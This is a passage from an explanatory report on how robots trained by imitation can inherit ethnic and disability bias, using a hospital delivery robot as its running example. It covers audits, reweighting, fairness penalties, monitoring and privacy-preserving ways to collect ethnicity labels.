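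Each prompt gives the same probabilities every time, so repeating it adds nothing, but changing the wording can change the result. GPT-3.5 gave a high probability that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "gypsy" a slur. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that auditors need to ask each question in several ways when testing models that answer questions about images. Of the five models they tested, the least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias.

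The study by Azeem and colleagues tested two language models that are now old, and no robot acted on their outputs. The prompts stated each person's identity, whereas a hospital robot would have to infer it from a camera image or be told it. The results show what could happen if a developer passed such descriptions to a model, but they do not measure how often robots discriminate in use.

Later evidence on video is mixed. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy at recognising people's actions varied little between demographic groups, with standard deviations below 2.3 per cent. But the models answered "standing" between 66 and 88 per cent of the time, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can look fair because its answers depend little on the person shown. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*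 (2026) proposes a framework for testing whether action recognition models respond to skin colour, using whole movement sequences instead of single frames.

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. Liu and colleagues tested one such model, π0, but varied only objects and cameras, not people. None of these studies measured how a vision-language-action model treats people of different ethnicities, although such an audit may exist elsewhere.

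### Did the demonstrations cause it?

The biases that Hundt et al. and Azeem et al. found probably came largely from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text and images. CLIPort's demonstrations taught it to move objects around a table, and its developers used CLIP unchanged. The two language models, as tested, had not learned from any robot demonstrations. Neither audit is therefore good evidence that a robot picks up prejudice from the people who demonstrate a task.

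The engineer could separate the two sources of bias by training four policies, two with a pretrained vision model and two without. In each pair, one policy would learn from simulated porters who give way to both groups equally, and the other from simulated porters who favour group A by a known amount. A gap that appeared only with the biased porters would come from the demonstrations, while a gap that appeared with fair porters and the pretrained model would point to pretraining.

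The closest experiment here varied how many demonstrations there were of each behaviour and did not involve prejudice. Parekh and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They compared a set of 21 demonstrations of each position with sets containing only 9 of one position and 27 of each of the others. In a second task, the arm had to open a drawer or move a slider, with either 15 demonstrations of each or 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained on each dataset ten times. In all five comparisons, the arm did significantly worse at a behaviour when it had fewer demonstrations of it.

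The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so a lack of data overall can't explain the result. The result supports the concern that a robot will be worse at passing wheelchair users if its demonstrations rarely include someone doing so. It doesn't establish whether a robot would copy a porter's habit of cutting in front of one ethnic group.

### Recruiting, reweighting and filtering

If the audit finds a gap, the engineer can first record more porters from different backgrounds with a wider range of visitors. Londoño and colleagues recommend data that represents the general population. Wider recruitment can't remove a prejudice that most of the new recruits share, and none of these studies measured how much it reduces a robot's bias towards people.

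Reweighting makes better use of existing recordings. In ordinary behavioural cloning, a behaviour that makes up a share ρ of the data also gets a share ρ of the influence on training. Parekh and colleagues show that if the average training loss is L, the loss on that behaviour alone could be as high as L/ρ. With L = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 2, so a good average can hide a very bad result for a rare case. Their simplest remedy gives each of the k behaviours the same weight:

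Loss = (1/k) × (sum of the average loss for each behaviour)

This improved success in both of their simulated tasks. But it would only partly help the unsteady walkers in the earlier example, who needed 1.5 metres of room when everyone else needed 1.0. If the robot can't tell the two groups apart, equal weights increase its passing distance from 1.025 metres to 1.25. That is still 25 centimetres too little for the unsteady walkers, and 25 centimetres more than the porters gave everyone else.

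Reweighting the demonstrations so that each group counts equally also leaves a prejudice in place if the robot can tell which group a person belongs to, because it still learns to give way to each group as often as the porters did.

Equal weights can also fail when some behaviours are harder to learn than others. Parekh and colleagues give the example of throwing a ball at a moving target, which is harder than dropping one into a large bin. An adaptive method raises the weight of whichever behaviour is furthest above a target loss, but someone has to choose the targets. If the target for one behaviour is impossibly low, training concentrates on that behaviour and neglects the rest. Parekh and colleagues' method estimates the lowest achievable loss for each behaviour and uses that as the target.

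Filtering removes demonstrations that make the policy worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method called CUPID, which runs the trained policy, estimates how each demonstration affected its success at the task, and selects the ones to drop. If success meant fast deliveries, CUPID might discard the recordings in which a porter waited for a slow walker. The engineer could make the measure of success penalize unequal treatment, but she would then need enough test encounters to estimate that treatment reliably.

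### Penalising unequal treatment

A fairness penalty changes what training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) penalises the squared difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision. Applied to the doorway, the objective becomes

Loss = imitation loss + λ(q_A − q_B)²

where q_A and q_B are the robot's probabilities of giving way to each group, and λ sets how much the gap matters. With the porters' rates of 60 and 40 per cent and equal numbers in each group, the best policy changes as follows:

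| λ | Gives way to A | Gives way to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |

The penalty makes the robot copy the porters less accurately, but that may be an improvement. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) argues that when the training data is biased, a fairness constraint can bring a model closer to the right answer, for which no data exists. If the porters should have given way to both groups half the time, a policy with λ = 1 is off by 3.3 percentage points for each group, while a perfect copy is off by 10.

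Tests of such penalties come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards rather than demonstrations. The 2022 method produced smaller gaps between Black and non-Hispanic white people than competing methods did at the same level of reward. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its penalty cut one measure of disparity in simulated games by up to 50 to 60 per cent, but was less effective when the groups did not interact.

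A policy can also satisfy a fairness constraint by treating everyone equally badly. In one example from *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023), a university knows only applicants' grades and group membership. Under either of two common definitions of fairness, its best policy is to admit no students. A robot that never gives way to anyone also has a gap of zero between groups, so the engineer should also set a minimum standard of treatment for every group.

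She must also decide which differences in treatment count as bias. In the earlier example, the porter gave way to patients he knew to be unwell. Requiring the robot to give way equally often to both ethnic groups would have made it ignore illness. Comparing unwell patients in one group with unwell patients in the other avoids this, provided the robot can tell who is unwell.

### Using human decisions as a baseline to beat

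Most fairness methods require a developer to specify how much accuracy to give up for fairness. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) avoids that choice by treating people's decisions as demonstrations to outdo. The model is trained to outperform each set of human decisions on accuracy and several measures of fairness at the same time.

For each measure k, the training penalty is

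max(0, α_k × (model's score − human's score) + 1)

where lower scores are better. Suppose α is 20 for both error and the gap between groups. The human is wrong 30 per cent of the time with a gap of 10 points, and the model is wrong 25 per cent of the time with a gap of 12. The penalty for error is 20 × (0.25 − 0.30) + 1 = 0, and the penalty for the gap is 20 × (0.12 − 0.10) + 1 = 1.4. Training therefore works on the gap, and continues until the model beats the human by a margin of 1/α, or 5 points. The method learns the values of α from the data.

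Memarrast and colleagues tested it on two standard datasets, neither involving robots. Adult has 45,222 census records for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000, with groups based on gender. COMPAS has 6,172 criminal justice records for predicting reoffending, with groups based on race. For each method, the table shows how many of 50 sets of reference decisions it beat on error and all three fairness measures at once. "Noisy" means the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the outcomes and group labels used to produce the reference decisions.

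| Method | Adult | Adult, noisy | COMPAS | COMPAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Fairness | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Combined penalty for three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Adjusting decisions to equalise positive rates | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Adjusting decisions to equalise error rates | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |

Beating every reference decision does not guarantee a fair result. On the COMPAS data without added noise, the Superhuman Fairness model beat them all but had the largest gap in equalised odds of any method tested, at 12.5 points. Equalised odds compares how often each group receives a positive decision among people with the same true outcome. The two adjustment methods also beat all the reference decisions, with gaps of 7.7 and 6.0 points.

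The "human" decisions were also synthetic. Memarrast and colleagues generated them with existing fairness software, so the model was compared with decision-makers already designed to be fair. They acknowledge that their approach assumes people mean well but make mistakes, and that a model that outperforms people with worse intentions might still be unfair. A robot with a 14-point gap would do better than porters with a 20-point gap, but visitors from group B would still have good reason to complain. The engineer could use the porters as a minimum standard but should also limit the size of the gap.

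### Correcting a robot already in use

An audit before release can't cover every visitor or every change in the hospital. Hurtado and colleagues propose a framework with two stages, learning and relearning. During development, the robot learns to navigate with social norms built into its training. After deployment, a monitoring system looks for systematic bias in the robot's decisions, warns the people responsible, and updates the navigation model.

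In the hospital, the monitor might find that the robot blocks wheelchair users more often than other visitors. The engineer would examine those encounters, add corrected examples or a penalty, retrain the policy and repeat the audit before returning the robot to the corridor. Hurtado and colleagues suggest ways to implement the framework and discuss three service and caregiving scenarios. These make the idea plausible but don't measure how much bias relearning removes.

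Monitoring is limited by the same shortage of data as the audit. If the robot met 20 people from each group a day, it would need almost three weeks to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point gap, and one group would be receiving worse treatment throughout. Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. With a fresh test each week at the 5 per cent level, a perfectly fair robot would have a 93 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. The engineer can use a stricter threshold for automatic checks and investigate serious individual complaints without waiting for statistical evidence.

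Feedback from users can make a policy more biased. Visitors who dislike the robot may avoid it and never correct it, while a prejudiced member of staff could correct it every day. Feedback should therefore be reviewed before it changes the policy, and the engineer should keep the previous version in case an update helps one group but harms another.

### Measuring ethnicity without exposing people

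To compare how the robot treats different ethnic groups, the hospital needs to know who belongs to each group, but a careful privacy officer would want to delete that information. *Libra-VLA* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model, illustrates this conflict. It reports that human faces in the training and evaluation data were anonymised or excluded, and it also warns that the model may have inherited biases from pretraining. Removing faces is sensible for a robot arm that handles objects, but an evaluation set without faces can't show whether the robot responds to them.

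Privacy and fairness sometimes require the same thing of a policy. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) limits how much someone could learn about a hidden characteristic by watching what a system does. At the doorway, seeing whether the robot gives way reveals about 0.03 bits about a visitor's group if it gives way to one group 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and none if the rates are equal. For a single decision, revealing nothing is therefore equivalent to giving way to both groups at equal rates. The paper presents this idea of fairness more tentatively for a long series of decisions. Training the policy this way still requires collecting group labels. Parikh and colleagues also found, with medical and tabular data, that removing demographic information from a model can itself create bias.

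Auditors can avoid this problem by collecting the information from paid testers instead of visitors. The testers can describe their own ethnicity and agree to its use in the audit. Hundt and colleagues similarly used photographs of people who had classified themselves, though the dataset offered only four racial categories and two sexes. They considered testing the robot with photographs of non-binary people, but decided against it after people in that community warned that the harm of creating such a dataset could outweigh the value of the evidence. They recommend assuming that a model like CLIP discriminates against a marginalised group unless someone has acted to prevent it.

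Using software to guess visitors' ethnicity would remove the need to ask them, but it would create the sensitive record that the hospital wanted to avoid, and it would misclassify some people. Those errors could hide a gap or make one appear where none exists.

If the hospital needs ethnicity labels for real visitors or its porters, it can store them separately from the recordings. One person would hold a list matching codes to ethnicities, another would hold the robot's measurements under the same codes, and an auditor would combine the two and report only totals. The auditor should leave out very small groups, because a figure for "Black porters on the night shift" identifies someone if only one porter fits that description.

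Visitors can also report their group through randomised response, so that nobody can be sure of any one visitor's true group from their answer. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each visitor privately draws a card that has a three in four chance of telling them to report their true group and otherwise tells them to report the other. If the robot gives way to A 60 per cent of the time and to B 40 per cent, the rates will be 55 per cent for visitors who report A and 45 per cent for those who report B. The engineer knows how the cards work, so she can double this ten-point gap to recover the true gap of 20 points. However, she needs about 390 encounters per reported group instead of 95.

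European law restricts the use of data about ethnicity but does not rule out using it to test for bias. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital delivery robot may not count as high-risk, so the hospital would need legal advice on whether it can rely on that rule or must ask for explicit consent.

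If the hospital deletes its labels after the first audit, it can't use those recordings to check whether a later version of the policy treats the same groups differently. The consent form should say how long the hospital will keep the labels, who can see them, and which later tests they are for.
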